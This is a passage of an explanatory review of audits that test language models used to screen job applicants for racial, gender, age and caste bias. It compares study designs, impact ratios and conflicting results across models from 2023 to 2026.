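Better engineering could move an employer from the third tool towards the first, but it couldn't remove the conflict between equalizing selection rates and avoiding errors. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, a tool with equal selection rates must make some mistakes. Even a tool that makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group will then advance a higher share of qualified people from some groups than from others, unless it never advances anyone unqualified. If the same share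 of each group is qualified, a tool can satisfy all of these measures at once.

The example assumes that somebody knows who is qualified, which in practice is often the main point in dispute. If the employer's test of qualification is biased against women, there might be 50 qualified women rather than 30, and the "perfect" selector would be rejecting 20 of them. An impact ratio of 0.6 doesn't prove that the test is biased, but it is a good reason to ask the employer for evidence that its criteria predict good work. An error rate calculated from those criteria can't show whether they do.

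Paired tests avoid some of this difficulty because auditors don't need to know who is qualified. They only need two applications with the same qualifications. That makes paired tests a good way to detect disparate treatment, but they don't show whether a criterion that disadvantages one group is relevant to the job.

### What names signal besides race

A name can suggest a person's social class, region and family history as well as race, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, treats its results as responses to everything a name conveys, not race alone. It cites research by Gaddis, who found that people associate a name less strongly with a race when the name is common among highly educated mothers of that race. An auditor who picks the most distinctively Black names may therefore also pick names that suggest a less educated family.

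An audit can misstate the racial gap if the names it compares differ in social status as well as race. Suppose a tool advances 30% of applicants with high-status White names, 26% with low-status White names, 28% with high-status Black names and 24% with low-status Black names. Comparing high-status White names with low-status Black names gives a gap of 6 points, but only 2 of those points come from race and the other 4 come from status. Including all four kinds of name would separate the two effects.

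A tool's associations are not enough to establish bias either. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname to an elite university, which is evidence that it associates the name with status. As the paper's title indicates, such associations do not reliably predict whether the name will affect the model's decisions.

Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name might drive the result. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty for each group and found that the choice of name within a group had little effect. But all twenty names in a group could still signal the same social class. Because the researchers chose the most typical names, their results may overstate the effect for the many people whose names are less distinctive.

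Changing the name also leaves other cues in place. If a Black applicant speaks in a recognisable dialect, some of it will remain in her interview transcript after the auditor gives her a White-sounding name. These mixed signals could hide part of the model's bias. Auditors can instead vary the dialect or state the applicant's race directly, but the choice of cue can change the conclusion, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates.

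Some traits are hard to signal with a name. Gaebler and colleagues tested only women and men because a name rarely identifies someone as non-binary. Age is hard to vary on its own. An earlier graduation date makes an applicant look older, but it also leaves more years to fill with work experience or gaps. The auditor then has to decide whether the older applicant should have more experience or the same amount, and either choice changes something besides age.

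### What employers, vendors and outsiders can test

An employer has its applicants' files, the cutoffs it used, the recruiters' final choices and records of how the people it hired later performed. It is usually the only party that can calculate an impact ratio for the whole hiring process, because each vendor has data only from its own stage. But a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, and it may not be able to examine how the vendor's model works.

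A vendor can test its own tool, for example by rescoring old applications with the names changed. It can also pool data from many employers to get larger samples, though Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling can hide failures in particular jobs. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at Eightfold, which sells hiring software, compared the company's scoring model with general language models on both accuracy and impact ratios. They did not have to guess candidates' gender or race because the candidates had declared both, and few outsiders could get such data. But Eightfold had a commercial interest in the result, so it would be better if someone independent could repeat the comparison.

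General language models are the easiest for outsiders to test because anyone can pay to use them. Gao and colleagues needed only job postings, invented candidates and access to the models. This kind of audit is cheap to repeat when a new model comes out. However, it tests a model with the auditor's instructions, and a commercial product built on the same model may use different instructions, extra filters and a cutoff the employer chose. It is also hard to say what a fair selection rate for a general model would be, because the model has no single pool of applicants. One company may use it to screen teachers and another to screen drivers. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) examined a range of technical fairness frameworks and found inherent challenges in applying each to language models.

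Outsiders can test a product in use by sending invented applications to real vacancies, as Kline and colleagues did. Any mix of software and people may have handled those applications, so outsiders could not tell which of them caused a gap between groups. Outsiders rarely see real applications. Gaebler and colleagues got theirs because the employer was a public body subject to a records request, but they still had to build their own screener.

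An independent auditor hired by an employer could in principle get the employer's data and the vendor's cooperation, and so run both kinds of test. New York City requires independent audits for some hiring tools, but it requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, not to run a paired test.

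## Which applicants do language models favour?

When two résumés match, language models favour the woman more often than the man, usually by a small margin. For race, audits from 2024 tended to find an advantage for White names, while a 2026 audit of fourteen models found that most of the newer ones slightly favoured Black names or showed no gap. Most of the measured gaps are between zero and three percentage points, or about one point or less on a 100-point scale. The best-known result, that White names were favoured in 85% of tests, sounds much bigger because it measures how often a gap appeared, not its size.

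### An early audit of GPT-3.5

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, tested GPT-3.5 with ten résumés for ten occupations, from mechanical engineer to nursing assistant. They tried each résumé under 32 names, four for each combination of gender and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). They separately asked GPT-3.5 to rate the résumé, its likelihood of interviewing the candidate and its likelihood of hiring them, each out of 100. They repeated every request 50 times, which produced 48,000 scores.

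The average racial gap was statistically significant for only one of the three instructions, which asked GPT-3.5 to rate the résumé. White names scored 0.8 points higher than Hispanic names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 1.1 higher than Asian names. On the interview question, women scored 0.3 points lower than men, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The researchers found larger differences when they asked GPT-3.5 to write résumés than when they asked it to score them. They gave the model only a name and asked for a US job applicant's résumé, ten times for each of the 32 names. The résumés for women had about 16 months less work experience than those for men. Fifteen of the 80 résumés with Asian names included work or education in Asia, while none of those with White or Black names included any outside the United States. These associations matter most if someone uses the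 model to add detail to a sparse résumé.

### What winning 85% of the tests means

Some language models, called retrieval models, turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning instead of writing an answer. Software can then use these numbers to calculate how similar two texts are. A screener built this way compares every résumé with the job description and forwards the most similar ones.

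Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models, all based on the open model Mistral-7B. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and chief executives. Each résumé appeared under many first names typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men, always with the surname Williams. They selected the top 10% of résumés for each job description, then tested whether one group had significantly more of those places than another. They ran this test for each model in each occupation, 27 tests in all.

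White names won 85.1% of the tests and Black names won 8.6%. Men's names won 51.9% and women's names 11.1%. In a comparison of White men with Black men, White men won all 27. (The racial percentages can't be shares of exactly 27 tests, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3. They would fit 81 tests, so the paper may have pooled results from three cutoffs.)

A win in these tests can be narrow or overwhelming. If a model fills 50 places, White names could win by 30 to 20 or by 50 to none. Black men's names never came out significantly ahead of White men's, but the models still selected many of them. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, their own summary for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report this result as Black men's names being "selected 0% of the time", which can be misread as meaning that no Black man was selected.

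Two years later, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the data in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, which made the size of the gap clearer. They had one of the three models, GritLM, pick the top 50 candidates from the White men and Black men for each job. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55% of cases.

Those figures look worse than they are, because the ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group that is, and so usually comes out below 1 even when a model has no preference. If coin tosses had filled the 50 places, the average ratio would have been about 0.81, and 48% of cases would have been below 0.8. This comparison is rough, because many of the candidates were copies of the same résumé under different names, but it suggests that the typical gap was modest. The extreme cases are harder to attribute to chance.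 The lowest ratio was 0.042, equivalent to a split of 48 places to 2, which coin tosses would almost never produce.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White and Black names that were equally common, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of the tests and White names in only 22.2%. The first set is closer to what an employer would receive, so it better indicates who would lose out. But it is weak evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to how familiar a name was.

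The result for gender is even less reliable. Women won slightly more tests than men among White names (25.9% against 18.5%) and far more among Black names (66.7% against 14.8%). Yet men won 51.9% of the tests that combined both races, which is hard to explain unless a few large gaps outweighed many small ones.

### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

In the largest scoring audit, all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. The audit, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3-70b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash score about 361,000 invented résumés out of 100. It drew each résumé's education, skills and work history at random from real résumés and assigned names at random.

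The most detailed figures are for GPT-3.5, which An and colleagues had tested first, in a 2024 preprint with the same title. The résumés were for 20 entry-level jobs. Compared with White men, the average scores were:

- 0.38 points higher for Black women
- 0.22 points higher for White women
- 0.30 points lower for Black men

Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled out the penalty for Black men. An audit that reported race alone would have missed both effects, which is a strong reason to analyse race and sex together.

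GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average penalty of 0.3 points could mean that about six Black men in every hundred lost five points and the rest lost nothing. An and colleagues calculated what would happen if an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants. Compared with White men, Black women's chances of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher, White women's 1.4 points higher, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. Those figures imply a selection rate of about 33% for Black men and 36% for Black women, and an impact ratio of about 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. Across all five models, the differences were roughly one to three percentage points.

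The pattern appeared both in jobs held mostly by men and in jobs held mostly by women. It also held when the researchers replaced a bare job title with a real job posting, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. Résumés from California and New York showed a larger advantage for women and a smaller penalty for Black men than résumés from Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues suggest that the model may pick up on a state's politics, but five states are too few to show this.

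*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) estimates that such biases could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 White women in the US labour force. These numbers are best read as an illustration, because they apply the effects of one cutoff to the whole entry-level job market, and few employers are likely to hire everyone who scores at least 80.

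An and colleagues' results also conflict with earlier ones. Armstrong and colleagues used the same model and a similar scale but found no overall advantage for women. Like An and colleagues, Gaebler and colleagues found in the Texas school study that models slightly favoured women, but they found that the models slightly favoured non-White candidates too.

Another 2025 audit, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), found that most models favoured men. It used 332,044 real job postings and had several mid-sized open-source models recommend whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. The bias towards men was strongest for higher-paid jobs. Women had lower callback rates in occupations where most workers are men and higher rates in those associated with women. An engineering firm and a care home could therefore use one of these models for screening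 and find that it favours men in one case and women in the other.

### Hired more often, offered less

A model can favour women in one decision and men in the next. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and three versions of Llama 2, to act as a hiring manager. They asked three separate questions about each candidate: how qualified is this person, would you hire them, and what total pay would you offer? They used 120 real résumés with common men's and women's names, then repeated the test with gender-neutral names followed by pronouns.

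Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. This is a relative figure, so a model that hired 50% of the men would hire about 57% of the women. Women also received higher qualification ratings in nearly all the tests. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer them less money. The largest gap was in Mistral's model, which in one version of the test offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

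Three cents on the dollar is less than the actual US pay gap, but it would come to as much as $1,800 a year on a $60,000 salary. An employer that checked only its selection rates would conclude that the tool favoured women and miss the lower pay offers. Results for non-binary candidates, whom the researchers identified by the pronouns "they/them", varied between models, and the models may not have interpreted the pronouns correctly.

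Although the paper came out in 2026, it is based on a 2024 master's thesis and the models it covers are old. It is better evidence about the models of 2023 than about current ones.

### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

The June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues is the broadest comparison of old and new models. They used 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs at large US companies and created four pairs of matched applicants for each. They told every model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, using the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable. A second test, with twice as many pairs, compared men with women of the same race.

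The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest, with gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names. Chance could explain the gaps in parentheses.

| Model | Applications advanced (race test) | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
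| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
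| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names and four had no clear racial gap. Of the twelve newer models with a gender result, ten favoured women and two had no clear gap. Correcting for the number of tests would make three of the smallest gaps statistically non-significant (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) but would not change the overall direction.

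Most of these gaps are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The exception is the gender gap in Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 22% of the men and 28% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.79. The largest racial gap, in Llama 3.1 8B, gives a ratio of about 0.93. But as Gao and colleagues point out, a screener that favours either group still treats applicants unequally.

A model with no clear gap can still be sensitive to names. Claude 3 Haiku gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,282 of the 24,024 racial pairs. It advanced only the applicant with the White name in 1,099 of these pairs and only the one with the Black name in 1,183, so there was almost no racial gap overall. But about one in five of the applicants it advanced had been paired with an otherwise identical applicant whom it rejected. The model may have been responding to particular names, or its answers may have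 varied slightly from run to run.

### Has the direction of bias really changed?

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models, but the claim that older models favoured men rests on little evidence. Only one of their fourteen models dates from 2023, and it is the one on which other audits disagree most. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, and Gerszberg and colleagues found the same for most of the 2023 models they tested. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable racial or gender bias in a small number of models, but they discount it because its résumés differed in more than the name.

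The other half of the claim is better supported. Thirteen newer models from eight developers all had racial gaps that were either unclear or in favour of Black names, which would be unlikely if models still tended to favour White names. However, models have not become steadily more neutral. OpenAI's small models did, with racial gaps going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but the newest model in the audit, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

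The test was also simpler than real screening. The models received the employer, job title, location and date of each posting, but not the duties or requirements. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applications in the race test and 45% in the gender test, even though the two sets of applications were very similar. Something else must have differed between the runs, so that model's figures are less trustworthy than those for the other models.

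*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) supports the view that recent models have only small biases on plain résumés. It first confirmed that three current models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, then tried to provoke bias by using weaker candidates, looser instructions and talk of "culture fit". Racial and gender bias remained very small, though one model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found bigger effects when it added realistic details about the company, with gaps of up to 11% in favour of Black candidates.

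All of these studies compare one group's names with another's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared résumés that had a name with the same résumés without one, and found that having a name could change the score. One version of Gemini gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a name than without, whether the name was male or female, and whether it was Black, Hispanic or White. One version of Claude gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score with either a man's or a woman's name. A comparison between men and women would miss both effects. But a résumé without a name is an odd baseline. Armstrong and colleagues replaced names with "anonymous" and "anonymized", got different scores for the two, and left both out of their analysis.

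### Real applicants with their names removed

Anzenberg and colleagues ran an outcome audit on roughly 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They compared nine general language models with Match Score, the hiring model that their employer, Eightfold, sells. Their software removed names, locations and contact details from each résumé before any model processed it. They then used each model's median score as the cutoff for selection.

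The lowest impact ratio of any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 among the nine general models, and eight of them were below 0.8. All nine passed on gender, with lowest ratios from 0.85 to nearly 1, but failed when the researchers combined race and gender. Match Score passed all three tests, with ratios of 0.96 for race, 0.93 for gender and 0.91 for the two together.

GPT-4o's largest gap was between Asian and Native American candidates, which the name experiments would not suggest. It selected 77% of Asian, 69% of White, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American candidates. Its failing ratio of 0.77 compares Native American with Asian candidates, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a pass. The ratio between Black and White candidates was about 0.96. Llama 4 Maverick had a similar pattern, but it also selected only 47% of Hispanic candidates, compared with 66% of Asian candidates.

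The models were not given applicants' names, so the gaps may come from proxies or from real differences in qualifications. Comparing only the candidates who went on to succeed would help tell these explanations apart.

Eightfold's own product, Match Score, came first on every measure of accuracy and nearly every measure of fairness. It ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with at most 77% for the general models. Candidates counted as successful if they reached an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, its measured accuracy would partly reflect the ratings' influence on them. Eightfold had also trained its model on hiring data, while the general models had only an instruction. The study is good evidence that a general model can produce large gaps among real applicants,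 but weaker evidence that Eightfold's model is the remedy.

### Age, disability, dialect and caste

There is much less evidence about other traits. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models for age bias using two opposing statements, that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers and that they benefit more from hiring older ones. All ten models rejected the first statement. They supported the second less strongly than they rejected the first, but nine of the ten leaned towards older workers overall. The effects were mostly small, and agreeing with a statement is very different from choosing between two applicants.

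*Minimal But Conditional* tested résumés and found that the models preferred candidates who appeared more experienced. Most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The remaining effect was modest and appeared when the instructions were casual. When Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent applicants, every one had graduated between 2010 and 2022. The model's default applicant was young, but that doesn't mean it would rate an older one lower. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested this more directly by asking models which of two applicants to interview for a real vacancy, after altering one to suggest, for example, an older Black woman. As its subtitle indicates, the models' biases were correlated, so an applicant rejected by one model may be rejected by others too.

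The main figure on disability comes from a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, which Wilson and Caliskan cite. ChatGPT ranked résumés that mentioned disability in connection with an award highest in only 25% of cases. Wilson and Caliskan note in their Brookings summary that such résumés can do worse than ones with no award. This result is more troubling than most of the gaps for names, but it concerns one product and is now two years old.

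None of these audits varied an applicant's dialect or caste, and the US names they used would not reveal caste. A polished résumé shows little of how someone speaks, so dialect is more likely to matter when a model scores interview transcripts.

### Direction and size of the main results

The table lists the audits by date of publication. Points are on a 100-point scale unless the table says otherwise.

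| Audit | What it tested | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5; 48,000 scores | Men 0.3 points higher on one of three instructions (borderline) | White names 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on one of three instructions |
| Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 | 3 retrieval models; 27 tests | Men won 51.9%, women 11.1% | White names won 85.1%, Black names 8.6%; reversed with equally common names |
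| An and colleagues, 2025 | 5 models; about 361,000 résumés (figures for GPT-3.5) | Women 0.45 points higher | Compared with White men, Black men 0.30 points lower, Black women 0.38 higher |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025 | Mid-sized open models; 332,044 postings | Most models favoured men | Not the subject |
| Anzenberg and colleagues, 2025 | 9 general models; about 10,000 real candidate–job pairs | Lowest impact ratios 0.85 to 1.00 | Lowest impact ratios 0.64 to 0.81 |
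| Gerszberg and colleagues, 2026 | 7 older models; 120 résumés | Women 14.46% more likely to be hired, but most models offered them less pay | Not the subject |
| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | 14 models; 24,024 racial pairs and 48,048 gender pairs per model | From 1.9 percentage points for men (GPT-3.5) to 5.8 for women | From 2.1 percentage points for White names (GPT-3.5) to 3.0 for Black names |
| *Minimal But Conditional*, 2026 | 3 current models | Very small | Very small |

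## Why do audits of language models disagree?

Audits of language models disagree partly because they give the models different tasks and different applications. The same model may favour one group when it rates applications one at a time and another when it ranks them side by side. Most of the disputed gaps are small enough that these differences in design, or chance, could reverse them. A September 2026 study tested five current models in three formats and found no racial or gender gap that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

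### Opposite results for GPT-3.5

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated minority applicants higher. A trend from older to newer models can't easily explain opposite results for one model. But the two audits had little in common besides the model:

| | Gao and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-3.5 | Dated May 2023 | January 2024 |
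| Question | Phone interview, yes or no? | Rating from 1 to 5, after a written summary |
| Application | Short invented profile | Real résumé and interview transcript |
| Jobs | Entry-level jobs at large companies | Teaching jobs in one Texas district |
| Source of names | Earlier field experiments | North Carolina voter file |

The two audits used different versions of the model, and OpenAI may have changed its behaviour between them. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 still rated minority applicants higher when they varied the instructions, the application materials and the school district, so these factors are less likely to explain the disagreement. The order of the applications can't be the cause, because both audits showed the model one application at a time. The most likely remaining explanations are differences in the names, the jobs and the type of question.

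The two audits could disagree simply because they used different types of question. GPT-3.5's answer was yes for 91% of the profiles, so a name could change the answer only for applicants near the bottom, whereas an average rating reflects everyone. Suppose that, among 100 applicants, a Black-sounding name raises the ratings of 20 strong ones from 4 to 5 and lowers the ratings of two weak ones from 3 to 2. The average rating rises by 0.18 points, but if the employer calls back everyone rated at least 3, the two weak applicants lose their callbacks. An audit of average ratings would report a bias in favour of Black applicants, while an audit of callbacks would report a bias against them. Neither audit shows that GPT-3.5 behaved this way, but their results could both be right.

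### Rating and ranking

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether changing only the format of an assessment could reverse its result. Fourteen models assessed 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When they rated requests singly from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White ones, or about one place lower in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions lower, a gap that chance could explain, and Black claimants ranked about level with White ones. The evidence for a reversal therefore comes mainly from the results for Asian claimants.

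Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the name, nearly every model split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, which disguised the comparison, the gap was $121, or about 5% of an equal share among four people. Some of that increase may be noise, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so random differences add to it instead of cancelling out.

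The test used a charity appeal rather than a job application, and it gave the models no hiring criteria to apply. The obvious next step was to repeat the test with résumés.

### Five current models, three formats

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested how five models judge applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. For each field, they took 12 invented applications and put 40 names on each, five for every combination of gender and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

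The main ranking test mixed strong and weak applications to make the comparison between names less obvious. Across all the groups of four, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list, so differences in quality or position could not produce a racial gap.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The test they had named in advance as the most important also showed no clear difference between rating and ranking in the gap between Black and White job applicants.

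In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). In the yes-or-no format, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points.

The small advantage in ratings may be real. It appeared in four of the five models and is about half the size of the advantage in the charity study. The estimate for lending was almost the same as for hiring, at 0.045 points. But when Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason before answering, the advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Employers may well use models with reasoning switched on, so the smaller figure could be closer to what applicants experience.

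An average across five models can also hide a bias in one of them. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 points on yes-or-no decisions. If one of five models had a gap of that size and the other four had none, the average gap would be about 0.2 points.

### How much bias could the test have missed?

A study can fail to find bias because there is none or because it isn't sensitive enough. One way to check is to plant a disparity, which means adding an artificial gap of known size to the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, measuring the gaps in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the results vary:

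| Planted gap | Gap the analysis found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger planted gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The disputed effects are about as small as the smaller gaps, so the test shows that the method can detect larger biases, but not that it would have detected one of the disputed size.

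Equivalence bounds answer that question better. An ordinary test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap larger than some limit, chosen in advance. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran chose 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in the charity study. Their first hiring estimate was too imprecise to rule this out, so they collected four times as many additional rankings. The combined estimate was a gap of 0.008 positions between Black and White applicants, with a standard error of 0.027. The test uses a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way:

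0.008 − 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052

Both ends of the interval are closer to zero than 0.067, so a gap as large as the one in the charity study is unlikely in hiring rankings. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result, which makes this evidence a little weaker than a fully planned test. For hiring ratings, the bound was 0.084 points and the limit was 0.090, so an advantage almost as large as the published one is still possible. The ranking tests for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the charity study's.

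These results can't certify a hiring product, because a product would add its own instructions, filters and cutoffs to the model. There were only 12 applications for each field, all invented, and names were the only sign of race or gender. The instructions were a few sentences long and included no selection criteria from an employer.

### When a model may not call it a tie

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that allowing or forbidding ties could remove or create an apparently severe bias. They ran 41,717 comparisons with nine models that anyone can download, using invented résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Some résumés had an extra paragraph on activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models had to choose one of two résumés, the impact ratio for minority candidates compared with Anglo ones was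 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared.

Chen and Xiao attribute the 0.39 to the test itself. When forced to choose between résumés, the models strongly favoured whichever came first. They also favoured résumés with an ethnically neutral extra paragraph over those suggesting any ethnic background, including Anglo. When the models scored each résumé separately, any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

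The ratio may not be spurious, though. The researchers showed pairs in both orders, so a preference for the first résumé should mostly cancel out, and something in the content must have affected the choice. But a model forced to choose can pick the same résumé every time even if it finds it only very slightly better, so 0.39 is a poor measure of how differently the models valued the candidates. That slight preference still decides who gets the interview if an employer's software must put one of two equal candidates first.

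How often models declare a tie also depends on the text. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models tied every group of applications that differed only in the name. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reworded one of two equally qualified résumés, and the models did not reliably decline to choose. Real applicants don't send identical résumés, so the many ties in name-swapping tests are weak evidence of how often a model would treat real candidates as equals.

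### First on the list or last

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the first-listed candidate gained an average of 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine rankings. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. Order mattered about as much as race or gender, but the margin of error is too wide to show that it mattered more.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a much stronger preference in the opposite direction. They tested four other models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. The résumés were invented, so the researchers knew which of two candidates was better qualified. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when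 it came last.

An audit that always listed the White candidate first could find a bias towards White applicants in one model and against them in another, even if both models were responding only to the order. Auditors can avoid this by rotating the candidates through every position. Employers, however, usually run the software once, with applications in the order they arrived. If they list applicants alphabetically instead, a model's preference for early or late positions could favour some ethnic groups over others, because surnames starting with certain letters are more common in some groups.

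### A yes or no can hide a difference

Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model to judge résumés: yes or no, a 1–5 rating, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. Among the first three, the score out of 100 responded most to changes in qualifications and the yes-or-no answer least. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0, a version without three required qualifications 59.5, and a version with three extra ones 81.2. When asked for a yes or no, it shortlisted all three versions every time.

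A yes-or-no audit could miss a bias in the same way. If a name lowered an applicant's score by ten points without changing the answer, the callback gap would be zero, but the bias would reappear when an employer ranked applicants by score. However, the same score can mean different things in different models. The cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so a cutoff of 60 for all four models would be stricter than one model's own answers and more lenient than another's.

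Roy and colleagues also varied Indian surnames associated with caste and found no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting, though individual scores differed widely. After they removed two qualifications from one résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is associated with a protected caste group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results. With so many names and résumés, some large differences are likely by chance, so the examples are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias.

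### Names, jobs and unequal applications

Leaving out each of the 40 names in turn changed Vohra and Ravikiran's main estimates by at most 0.02 standard deviations, so no single name accounts for their results. A different list could still give a different answer. Wilson and Caliskan's results reversed when they switched to Black and White names that were equally common. Running GPT-3.5 on the same applications with each audit's names would show whether the lists explain its opposite results in the two audits.

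The job and the applicant's qualifications can also change which group a model favours. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored White men 9.6 points lower than Black men with the same résumé for a human-resources job. When the applicant was underqualified for a senior fraud-prevention job, it scored Black women 12.5 points lower than White women. The study used only three first names for each combination of race and gender, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, an auditor who tested only one of these jobs could easily have generalised the result to the whole model.

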